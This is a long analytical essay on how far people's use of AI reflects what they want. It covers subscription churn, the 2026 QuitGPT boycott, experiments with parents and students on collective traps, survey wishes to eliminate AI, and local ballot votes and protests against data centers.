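People may value AI even if few of them pay for it. Someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT and declines a $20 plan has shown only that the extra features aren't worth $20 to them. Their choice doesn't show whether the free version is worth $5 or $500 to them.

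Egan and colleagues found that AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Some of those who left moved to a rival, especially around the release of a new model, and others presumably went back to a free version. A count of subscribers in any one month therefore includes many people who are still finding out whether they want the product.

Browsing records can show more than payments do. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. To infer what people used ChatGPT for, they looked at the other sites visited within half an hour, and found that people mostly used it for productive tasks such as education, job searches and research. Households that had spent more time on sites whose work ChatGPT could do, before it existed, were more likely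 to adopt it, and the researchers used this pattern to estimate its effects. Adoption did not change the time spent on productive tasks but greatly increased leisure browsing.

The estimated increase, to more than four times the previous level, is so large that its direction is easier to believe than its size. The data also exclude phones. Blank and colleagues interpret the extra leisure as a gain in welfare. That follows if people spend their free time as they wish, but Sen would ask whether they were glad to have spent it watching videos.

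### Pressured use and hidden use

People can become AI users without choosing to. The Information reports that Google began to include its Gemini chatbot by default in Workspace, its office software for companies, and raised the price slightly. A company that renews Workspace for its email now pays for Gemini too, so its payment shows very little about whether anyone there wants the chatbot. Some employers also require their staff to use AI.

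But pressure can also push measured use below what people would choose. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy in one group, but in another also saw how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI's. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator couldn't see this and 26.2% when the evaluator could. Accuracy was also lower in the second group, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

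The workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in the same job with the same AI, so they had no good reason to hide their reliance on it. But their fear was realistic, because when Almog later had returning workers rate one another, the raters penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured of their good record didn't help.

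Fear of being judged affects how people answer surveys about AI use as well as how they use it. Almog cites work by Yier Ling, Alex Imas and a colleague in which people under-reported their AI use even in a low-stakes university survey. Some survey-based adoption figures are therefore probably too low, while company counts that include bundled products are too high as measures of demand. These errors won't fully cancel out, because they affect different people. For example, a freelancer whose clients distrust AI has a reason not to mention using it, while a clerk has a reason to exaggerate if their manager tracks chatbot use.

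In a June survey of 2,055 UK adults, described in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70% said it would be difficult or impossible to avoid being exposed to AI even if they wanted to. Exposure is broader than use and could include reading an AI summary above search results or having software screen a job application. Most people would find these harder to avoid than a chatbot. Nobody has tested the respondents' belief by trying to live without AI. Still, when people can't avoid AI, their contact with it isn't evidence that they want it. In another King's College London survey, 48% of the public would rather have avoided AI-based technologies, although more people expected to use AI in the future than expected not to.

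### What does quitting reveal?

People may stay with a product out of habit or pressure, so leaving it might be better evidence of what they want. The best-measured boycott of an AI company began at the end of February 2026, and no boycott in 2025 seems to have been measured as well. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon after its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, rejected the deal. ChatGPT users responded by spreading the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posting guides to moving to Claude (Fortune, 2026).

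*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports early data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store. Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

However, a large percentage increase in a small number can still leave a small number. If one user in a thousand removed the app on a normal day, a 295% rise would mean about four in a thousand. Lee found that ChatGPT's daily US app users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below their level of the previous week. The QuitGPT campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, or one for every 600 of the 900 million weekly users that IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) gives for ChatGPT. According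 to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the 1.5 million included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website.

The effect faded gradually. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had more users than in 2025. Reuters (2026) reported that it passed a billion monthly app users in May. In June, the campaign was still urging people to delete the app, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

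ChatGPT had long been losing ground to its rivals. Its market share fell below 50% in March, from 81% two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* (2026). Claw Times (2026), using card data from about 28 million US consumers, reports that Claude was already gaining paying customers at a record rate between January and February, and credits a Super Bowl advertising campaign among other causes. The boycott probably sped up this shift, but these figures don't show by how much.

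Paying customers were slower to leave than the app charts suggested. YipitData used emailed receipts to follow 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT, although the method may miss some cancellations. Among 2,439 people who had paid for both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. This shows a preference for Claude among people who knew both products, but the quality of the models could explain it just as well as the Pentagon contract could.

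Leaving ChatGPT out of principle while still thinking it the better chatbot is a good example of what Sen calls commitment. A company that assumed these people left because of quality would try to fix the wrong thing. They also gave up little by switching, because Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly see the main AI services as close substitutes. Those who moved to Claude kept using AI, so their leaving is evidence of how they want an AI company to behave, but not of whether they want less AI.

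We also can't conclude that everyone who stayed approved of the contract. Many had probably never heard of it, and those who objected could reasonably think that canceling one account wouldn't change Pentagon policy.

People who want less AI in their own lives may limit their use rather than quit. In the June survey, King's College London found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limited their use, most often because of concerns about privacy and security. Young adults were more likely than older ones both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. A student who asks a chatbot for recipes but chooses not to use it for her essays would still count as a user in most usage statistics.

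## Why would people buy AI and also want it restricted?

A mother can pay for her son's chatbot and also tell a pollster that schools should ban chatbots without contradicting herself. When she buys the subscription, she is deciding what is best for her son given what other families do, whereas her answer to the pollster is about what every family should do, including her own.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben each have a teenager in the same class, and an AI subscription costs one point. Both parents believe that relying on AI will weaken a child's thinking skills in the long run, which they count as a loss of three points. If only one child has the tool, that child gets ahead and their parent gains five points. The other child falls behind and their parent loses eight, because both parents dread falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead. If both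 children have the tool, neither gets ahead. Each cell gives Ana's total first and then Ben's.

| | Ben doesn't buy | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't buy | 0, 0 | −8, +1 |
| Ana buys | +1, −8 | −4, −4 |

If Ben doesn't buy, Ana gets +1 by buying and 0 by abstaining. If he does buy, she gets −4 by buying and −8 by abstaining. Buying is better for her either way, and Ben is in the same position, so they both buy and end up at −4. A ban would leave them both at 0, so they would both vote for it but keep buying until it took effect.

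This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. It arises from an externality, because Ana's purchase harms Ben's child and the price doesn't reflect that harm. Ana would also pay more for the tool once Ben has bought it, because its value to her, before subtracting the price, rises from two points (5 − 3) to five (8 − 3).

If Ana and Ben instead thought the tool would add two points to each child's skills, they would both buy it, both end up at +1, and see no reason to vote for a ban. Whether real buyers face a dilemma like this depends on what they believe about the product and how they respond to other people's use of it.

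### An experiment with parents

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied both demand for AI and support for restricting it among parents of teenagers. The first of their two main experiments had 993 participants, all American, and the second had 999 from the United States, Britain and Canada. The researchers offered a three-month subscription to a premium chatbot, worth $60, for the teenager's education.

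Each parent named the most money she would give up for the subscription. The researchers picked one participant in a hundred and drew a random cash bonus for each person picked. A parent who had named more than the bonus got the subscription, and otherwise she got the cash. This gives parents a reason to answer honestly. If the subscription is worth $25 to her and she names $40, she may miss a $30 bonus she would have preferred. If she names $10, she may get a $15 bonus when she would have preferred the subscription.

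Each parent named four sums of money, one for each case in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. The researchers promised to apply whichever case was closest to the truth. In the first experiment, the average sum rose by $1.83 for every ten extra percentage points of use, from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%.

The stakes were a little less real than this suggests, because only the answers for 80% were likely to count. Actual use turned out to be above 70% in every sampled region except South Dakota. But parents didn't know this and thought all four cases fairly likely. A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded half of the recruits for failing a question about how the bidding worked. Those who remained may be more calculating than most parents.

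In the first experiment, the researchers told all the parents that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a study in which high-school students who had used GPT later did nearly 20% worse at quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, and their estimates fell by about 16 percentage points relative to the other group's. They offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but 57% of them preferred a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other group.

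Of the 993 parents, 458 let their teenager use AI at least occasionally but would have preferred that no student could use it. When the researchers asked these parents why, 20% cited other people's use, such as the fear that their child would fall behind. That was the most common type of answer, and the researchers consider 20% a lower bound. Others said they allowed AI only for hobbies, supervised its use, or couldn't control what their teenager did. These parents can also want a ban without contradicting themselves, but they aren't in Ana's dilemma.

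The researchers' model gives an exact condition for that dilemma, which they call a *rat race*:

long-run loss + price ≤ short-run gain ≤ long-run loss + price + harm of being left behind + value of classmates keeping their skills

The first inequality means the parent buys, and the second means she would rather AI didn't exist. When Ben buys, Ana's short-run gain from buying is 8, which is between 4 and 12 (the example gives no value to classmates' skills).

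It is harder to explain why the warning didn't reduce demand. If Ana learned that the long-run loss was four points instead of three, she would still buy, but she should offer a point less. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a child's own skills matter less when classmates have lost theirs, so bad news about everyone's skills could partly offset its own effect on demand. An exact offset would be quite a coincidence. A simpler possible explanation is that 94.5% of the teenagers already used AI, mostly free versions, so turning down a premium plan would have done little to protect them.

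The result was different in the second experiment, which left out the message about the benefits of AI. There, the warning cut offers by about $4, or nearly a fifth. Warnings may reduce demand only when people don't also hear about the benefits.

### Pressure or imitation?

A parent who hears that 80% of teenagers use AI may infer that it works, just as someone who sees a crowded restaurant may infer that the food is good. Economists call this *social learning*. It would explain the rising bids even if parents felt no pressure, but it would also make them think better of the product and less inclined to ban it.

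Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. In one, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was almost the same in both groups. In the other, 674 American parents read a true statement that about 40% or 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Reading the higher figure didn't significantly improve parents' ratings of the chatbot or reduce their support for a ban.

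This evidence against social learning is not strong. The true statements changed parents' beliefs about other teenagers' use by only 15 percentage points, a quarter of the range in the bidding experiments. At $1.83 for every ten points, a change of that size would raise bids by less than $3, and any change in perceived quality could easily be too small to detect.

The parents' direct answers suggest that they feel pressure to let their children use AI because other children do. In the experiment with 200 parents, most thought a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, and most said they wouldn't let their child use it if no classmates did. If they had only learned from others that AI was good, they would have had less reason to stop when the others stopped. The questions were hypothetical, though, and the parents didn't have to act on their answers.

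### Product market traps

The idea came from earlier research on social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, described a *product market trap*, in which many people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. They ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, first on TikTok and then on Instagram, and asked about three situations:

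| What the student values for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the app while others keep it | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping the app after the researchers have offered others money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone on campus, including the student, keeping the app | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay to have everyone on campus, including themselves, go without the app. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having their app on campus. Non-users wanted the apps gone even more than users did.

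A draft of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, includes a formula that connects the first and third rows:

value of having the product = value of its existence − value of being without it while others have it

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79). The average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. Someone measuring consumer surplus in the standard way would record only the $55 and conclude that TikTok benefits its users. For Ana, once Ben has bought, the same formula gives 4 = −4 − (−8).

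The students' choices might not take effect, because the researchers said they would carry out the campus-wide shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%. To check that students weren't just hostile to technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued having these apps available, and only 5% preferred a world without them (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that arranges collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

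How far this applies to AI depends on what people use it for. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form gets the same help whether or not the neighbors use chatbots, just as with a map app, and would gain nothing from a general ban. A job applicant who uses a chatbot to polish a cover letter gains partly by looking better than other applicants. When they all polish their letters, much of that advantage disappears, but any applicant who stops risks looking worse than the rest. Traps are therefore most likely where people compete for grades, jobs or promotions.

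The experiment with parents comes closest to finding one in AI, but it covers only education and did not estimate the ban's monetary value. Nobody seems to have measured what chatbot users would pay, or would need to receive, for everyone around them to go without chatbots. Until someone does, the estimates of consumer surplus in the previous section could be accurate for help with tax forms but much too high for help with cover letters.

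### Good for me, bad for society

People can want restrictions on something they use even if they aren't trapped into using it. A driver can enjoy her car and still want limits on exhaust fumes, because most of the fumes she breathes come from other people's cars.

Some worries about AI are about what other people might do with it, and giving up a chatbot does little to protect anyone from a scammer who uses one. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics asked adults in Great Britain how AI might affect their lives (ONS, 2026). The benefits they chose most often came from using AI themselves, such as access to learning (29%) and an easier job (25%). The harms they chose were mostly things other people might do with it. Eighty-one percent mentioned difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater risk of cybercrime.

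This helps explain why people often expect AI to be better for themselves than for society, as Americans did in the ABC News poll. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. In four of the six countries, more people expected generative AI to improve their own lives than to worsen them. But pessimists about its effect on society clearly outnumbered optimists in three countries, including the United States.

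Externalities are only one possible cause of the gap between what people expect AI to do to them and what they expect it to do to society. Americans show a similar gap when they rate their own member of Congress, whom they tend to think better of than Congress as a whole. Voters know their own lives from experience but learn about society largely from the news, so the gap over AI could reflect gloomy coverage as much as real harm to others. Not everyone shows the gap. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, those under 30 were the most likely to expect harm both to society and to themselves, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

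### A wish without a price

In June 2026, 42% of British adults told YouGov that they would eliminate generative AI if they could, and 22% were undecided. Among those aged 18 to 24, 55% would eliminate it (Hale, 2026, *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers*).

The headline of YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* puts weekly use at half of the population. These users and the 42% who want AI gone could in principle be entirely different people, since the two shares add up to less than 100%. The figures therefore don't show that millions of Britons are trapped into using something they want gone. Counting use over a longer period adds little evidence. Britain's technology department found that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI within three months (DSIT (2026)), which guarantees an overlap of only about 1%. The true overlap is surely larger, since young adults are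 both keen users of AI and keen to eliminate it, but a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions to measure it.

Respondents also didn't have to consider losing a tool they use at work, or how Britain would enforce the rule while other countries kept their AI. Asking people what they would give up for the rule makes them weigh it against something else they want, and the amount they would give up shows how much they care.

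The social media research suggests that such wishes can be trusted only in part. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students who said they would prefer a world without an app also tended to pay more to shut it down on campus. What students said with no money at stake was therefore a good guide to who disliked the app more, but it didn't reliably show how many wanted it gone. Among TikTok users, 33% said they preferred a world without it, but 60% put a negative value on it when money was at stake. Among Instagram users, 57% said they preferred a world without it, but only 46% put a negative value on it when money was at stake.

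The results probably differ partly because the questions do. A student might welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus but not want it to vanish forever. We can't assume that YouGov's 42% is too high just because respondents didn't have to pay for what they wished for. A survey could instead give each respondent a real chance to pay £20 for a month in which everyone in their workplace or college went without generative AI.

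### Citizens, consumers and cheering crowds

The people discussed so far want restrictions for their own or their children's benefit. The philosopher Mark Sagoff thought that people often want something as citizens that they don't want as consumers. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would go if Disney built the resort, yet they almost unanimously opposed building it.

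Sagoff thought the students were judging what the country ought to do, not reporting what they would enjoy. He considered it a mistake to price such a judgment, like settling a criminal trial by asking how much each juror would pay for the verdict. Many opinions about AI seem to be judgments of this kind. Few of the Americans who told Rutgers that AI shouldn't decide parole alone will ever face a parole board, but they can care who decides without being in a trap themselves.

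Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky gave a less flattering account in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argued that voters resemble fans at a football match, who cheer because they enjoy supporting their side and not because they think cheering will change the score. Suppose a ban would cost a chatbot user $1,000, and her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the result. Voting for the ban then costs her, on average, a tenth of a cent:

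$1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.001

An AI user's vote is very unlikely to decide whether AI is banned. If the satisfaction of taking a stand against technology companies outweighs that small risk, she will vote for a ban that she would hate to live under. Her answer to a poll is even less likely to change anything. A preference that someone states for the satisfaction of stating it is called an *expressive preference*.

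The rat-race theory fits an awkward result from the experiment with parents. Warning them about AI had almost no effect on their bids, where money was at stake, but a large effect on their answers about a ban, where nothing was at stake. A rat race would produce this pattern, but so would parents using the ban question simply to express their views. Their response to other teenagers' use is harder to explain as self-expression, because it showed up in their bids.

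But Brennan and Lomasky's argument shows only that people *could* vote carelessly, because voting for a rule costs them very little. A voter who risks only a tenth of a cent is also free to set her own interests aside and think about what would be fair, which is the attitude Sagoff wanted from citizens.

### The self-driving car

A study of self-driving cars found a similar conflict, but a different result when people considered a law. For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would do this, but preferred that their own car protect its passengers.

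A law requiring every car to minimize deaths could have resolved the conflict, but participants were reluctant to support one. They also said they would be less likely to buy a car under such a law, with the median likelihood falling from 59 to 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. People don't always vote for a rule that they see would be better for everyone, so we can't assume Ana and Ben would support a ban.

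Later research supports the moral judgment more clearly than the gap between that judgment and what people would buy. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and found a strong general preference for saving more lives, but it didn't ask participants which car they would buy. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) reported that people's moral judgments and choice of car both changed when the scenario made them consider the positions of passengers and pedestrians alike. Some of the original conflict may therefore have come from asking people to imagine only one position at a time. All of these studies compared hypothetical answers with each other, not with actual purchases.

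### Telling the explanations apart

A person who uses AI and wants it restricted may be trapped into using it, may be judging as a citizen what is good for society, or may be expressing a feeling. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | Trap | Citizen's judgment | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer becomes more likely to take effect | Support for the restriction holds | Support mostly holds | Support falls |
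| The restriction covers only a school far away | Support falls | Support holds | Support holds |
| Everyone around her stops using the product | She stops too | She may carry on | She carries on |

The social media draft includes some evidence on the first test. Students who thought the campus-wide shutdown more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence. If they had only been expressing a feeling, the prospect of a real shutdown should have made them more cautious. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and students who disliked the app may have thought the shutdown more likely because they wanted it to happen.

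If supporters of a ban secretly kept using AI, that wouldn't prove they were hypocrites. People who use AI only to keep up with others would also be tempted to cheat, because they would gain an advantage over those who obeyed. A binding agreement would be more informative. A school could ask parents to vote on a term without AI, tell randomly chosen classes that the vote had either a 10% or a 90% chance of taking effect, and then carry it out at those odds.

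## Whom do protesters and local voters speak for?

In 2026, dozens of American towns voted on the data centers that run AI, though Americans have not voted on whether to restrict AI itself. Many of those votes followed months of petitions and crowded hearings. People choose whether to protest, so protesters may not resemble their neighbors, and the votes are a rare chance to check.

### What a crowd can tell an official

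Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) explains why a politician should pay attention to a crowd of protesters. Each resident knows something about how a policy affects them, and protesting takes time. People who are barely affected stay home, so a large crowd is evidence that the policy hurts many people. But some people, whom Lohmann calls extremists, would protest whatever they knew about the policy. A sensible politician subtracts the number of extremists she expects and changes course only if enough protesters remain.

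Suppose a company wants to build a data center in a town with 10,000 ordinary residents and 200 activists who object at every hearing. (These numbers are invented.) Attending costs a resident the equivalent of $50, and she believes that her presence raises the chance of stopping the project by one percentage point. She attends if

harm to her × 0.01 > $50

so she must expect to lose more than $5,000. If the project would hurt few people that badly, 1% of ordinary residents attend and the crowd numbers 300. If it would hurt many, 5% attend and the crowd numbers 700. An official who knows about the 200 activists can tell the two cases apart.

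In a similar town with 600 activists, a crowd of 700 would include only 100 ordinary residents, so it would be as weak a sign of harm as a crowd of 300 in the first town. Officials seldom know how many activists to subtract, but they can look for unfamiliar faces. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) applied the theory to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, which grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to hundreds of thousands within weeks. The demonstrations were powerful largely because they included ordinary citizens whom the government couldn't dismiss as dissidents.

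Even a perfect discount leaves out people with little at stake. If 500 residents would each lose $6,000 and the other 9,500 would each gain $400 through lower taxes, the losses total $3 million and the gains $3.8 million. But none of the 9,500 would attend, because raising the chance of getting $400 by one percentage point is worth only $4.

### Who speaks at local hearings

The best evidence on who attends such hearings comes from disputes over housing. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to match speakers to voter records. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners. About 63% of their comments opposed the proposed housing and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places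 voted to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

This is *participation bias*, the error that arises when the people who turn up differ from the population observers take them to represent. Opposing comments outnumbered supporting ones by about four to one, although supporters narrowly outnumbered opponents in the referendum. If the comments and the referendum had addressed the same question, opponents would have been about five times as likely as supporters to comment. The true ratio may be lower, because someone can vote for affordable housing in general and still object to a large building next door.

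Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of data center hearings. If the fivefold ratio applied to them, 83% of the people taking sides at a hearing would be opposed in an evenly divided town, and 95% would be opposed in a town where 80% of residents were. A planning board would struggle to tell the two towns apart from their hearings.

Making meetings easier to attend doesn't necessarily make the speakers more representative. *Still Muted* (Einstein et al., 2023) found that when Massachusetts towns moved their meetings online during the pandemic, the speakers were about as unrepresentative as before.

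### How many projects have protesters stopped?

The most widely quoted figures on the protests come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition "blocked or delayed" at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The Week's *The data center backlash* changed this to 75 projects "blocked or canceled", which suggests none of them will open. The tracker's public summary doesn't separate cancellations from delays, and the company sells the project-by-project data.

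According to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, developers canceled at least 25 projects in 2025, and nearly 100 faced some opposition. This suggests that about three in four contested projects had not been canceled.

It is also hard to tell what stopped a project. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer that withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, but residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. The protests might have caused the zoning changes, or the changes might have delayed the project anyway. Electricity is another common obstacle. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 would be late,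 with trouble getting power a big reason. Some projects that protesters appeared to delay would therefore have been late even without the protests.

Disruption fell in the second quarter to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, but only to 843 in the second. A group may be a national organization or a handful of neighbors, so these counts don't show how many people took part.

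One online petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter. People can sign it from anywhere in less than a minute. By Lohmann's reasoning, the signatures are weaker evidence of strong feeling than a few hundred residents giving up an evening, and they are no evidence of what people in Tennessee think.

### The votes of November 3

Many people who would never attend a hearing vote on local measures, particularly when the vote coincides with a national election. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side in favor of limits won 40 of 41 local measures in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and all six held earlier in the year. If the protesters had been a loud minority, their side should have lost more often.

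Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centers, so a general tendency to vote yes can't explain the results. Nine of the 40 votes were only advisory, and people could use those to express a feeling at no risk. But voters also sided against data centers in the other 31, which concerned actual rules, sites or agreements.

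The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to require reviews of certain developments, including data centers. Some voters may have opposed it because it meant more paperwork for other kinds of building.

Many of the Ohio results were lopsided:

| Place in Ohio | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Require financial guarantees from data center developers who want tax breaks | More than 87% in favor |
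| Trenton | Ban large data centers | 80% in favor |
| Wilmington | Rezone four sites so that a data center could be built | About 80% against, on all four |
| Piqua | Ban data centers within the city | About two to one in favor |

The Trenton figure comes from *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026), and The Highland County Press reported the others in *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Piqua's voters also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives an overall figure of 77% against data centers.

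Trenton is a particularly good test because its council tried to keep the ban off the ballot. The council refused to certify the residents' petition, arguing that it needed 820 signatures, a tenth of the city's 8,197 registered voters. The residents said the threshold depended on how many people had voted, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously agreed with them, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026). The ban then won four-fifths of the vote.

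Nobody seems to have compiled turnout for the 41 measures, but we can work out how much it could matter. Suppose only half of Trenton's registered voters took part. Those who voted against the ban would then be 10% of registered voters. For opponents to be a majority of all registered voters, more than 80% of non-voters would have to be against the ban. It is hard to see why non-voters would oppose it as heavily as voters supported it. In Piqua, where the margin was narrower, only about two-thirds of non-voters would have to be against the ban.

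The Massachusetts speakers and the Ohio petitioners were both small, self-selected groups, but only the petitioners agreed with most voters. Protesters can differ from the public in age, income and how strongly they feel, and still be right about what most people want.

### Which places got to vote?

Forty victories in 41 contests show what voters wanted in the places that held votes, but those places were far from a random sample. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Ohio's 21 came from 18 communities, because Wilmington held four votes on the same day. The state has more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships, so fewer than 1% of them held a vote.

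A town usually votes on data centers only when residents have a reason to worry about one and people are willing to organize. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a group campaigning against large data centers, helped many of the Ohio communities draft their ballot language. Organizers have little reason to spend months collecting signatures where they expect to lose.

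Suppose that only half of the country's towns had a majority in favor of limits, and that organizers could tell which ones. If they forced votes only in those towns, they would win nearly every time. Someone who looked only at the results would conclude that the whole country favored limits.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, for two reasons. Elected officials put some of the measures on the ballot, and voters decided those against data centers too, leaving aside any role officials had in Harwood. Some of those officials were proposing limits, so they weren't all testing support for development. Opponents also won by wide margins. If organizers had been choosing towns where they had a slight advantage, we would expect more close results and a few more defeats. The results are strong evidence about towns that face a project and have organized opponents, and weaker evidence about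 other towns. National polls, which don't depend on where anyone organized, also find that most people oppose having a data center nearby.

A local ballot also has a small electorate by design. Someone who lives a mile outside the city limits may hear a data center's cooling fans but can't vote. Neither can people elsewhere who use the AI models, or construction workers from the next county who want the jobs.

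The same caution applies to campaigns that never reach the ballot. Volunteers who wanted to add a ban on large data centers to Ohio's constitution had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures, spread over half of the state's counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). That is about 4,600 signatures a day. Henry reports in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that they missed the 2026 ballot and are now aiming for 2027. We can infer from their failure that collecting signatures at that rate is hard for volunteers, but almost nothing about how Ohioans would have voted.

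### How governments responded

The strictest responses have come from local governments and their voters. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, permanently banned data centers after a company proposed to build one there. The Week describes this as the first such ban in an American city and counts at least 67 other towns with temporary bans. This count was made before the November votes, and such counts vary greatly. Rogelberg reports 125 local moratoriums in Ohio alone.

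State governments have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused data center construction until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April but conceded that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done in other states, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. In November, three measures for six-month moratoriums passed in Maine, and the state elected a new governor, Hannah Pingree, who has called for a pause.

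New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers in May, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early July. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott made recommendations for the next legislative session, including cooling systems that reuse water and a requirement that new data centers contribute to the state's electricity supply. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

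Other governors chose financial measures. Florida's Ron DeSantis signed a law barring utilities from passing data centers' costs on to ordinary customers, and Ohio's Mike DeWine paused tax breaks for AI facilities. These measures address some of the protesters' complaints without stopping construction. The Week reports that few politicians supported a general pause or ban.

Politicians also give way to determined minorities, so these responses don't establish that the protesters represent most people. In Utah, the president of the state senate and two county commissioners lost Republican primaries after helping to approve a huge data center. A politician who sees this will worry about voters who would change their vote over a data center, even if they are a small share of the electorate. But candidates win and lose for many reasons, so their results are harder to interpret than those of a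 ballot question on data centers.

### Protests against AI companies

Few people have joined street protests against AI development itself. PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt work on the most powerful models, drew about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind. In June 2026, hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their graduation ceremony to protest a speech by Google's chief executive, though Fortune reported in its headline that the protest "wasn't all about AI".

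A hunger strike demands about as much of a person as peaceful protest can, so it is excellent evidence of how strongly that person feels, but not of how many people agree. In Lohmann's terms, an official would subtract the hunger strikers and most of the 60 protesters in London before looking at the rest of the crowd.

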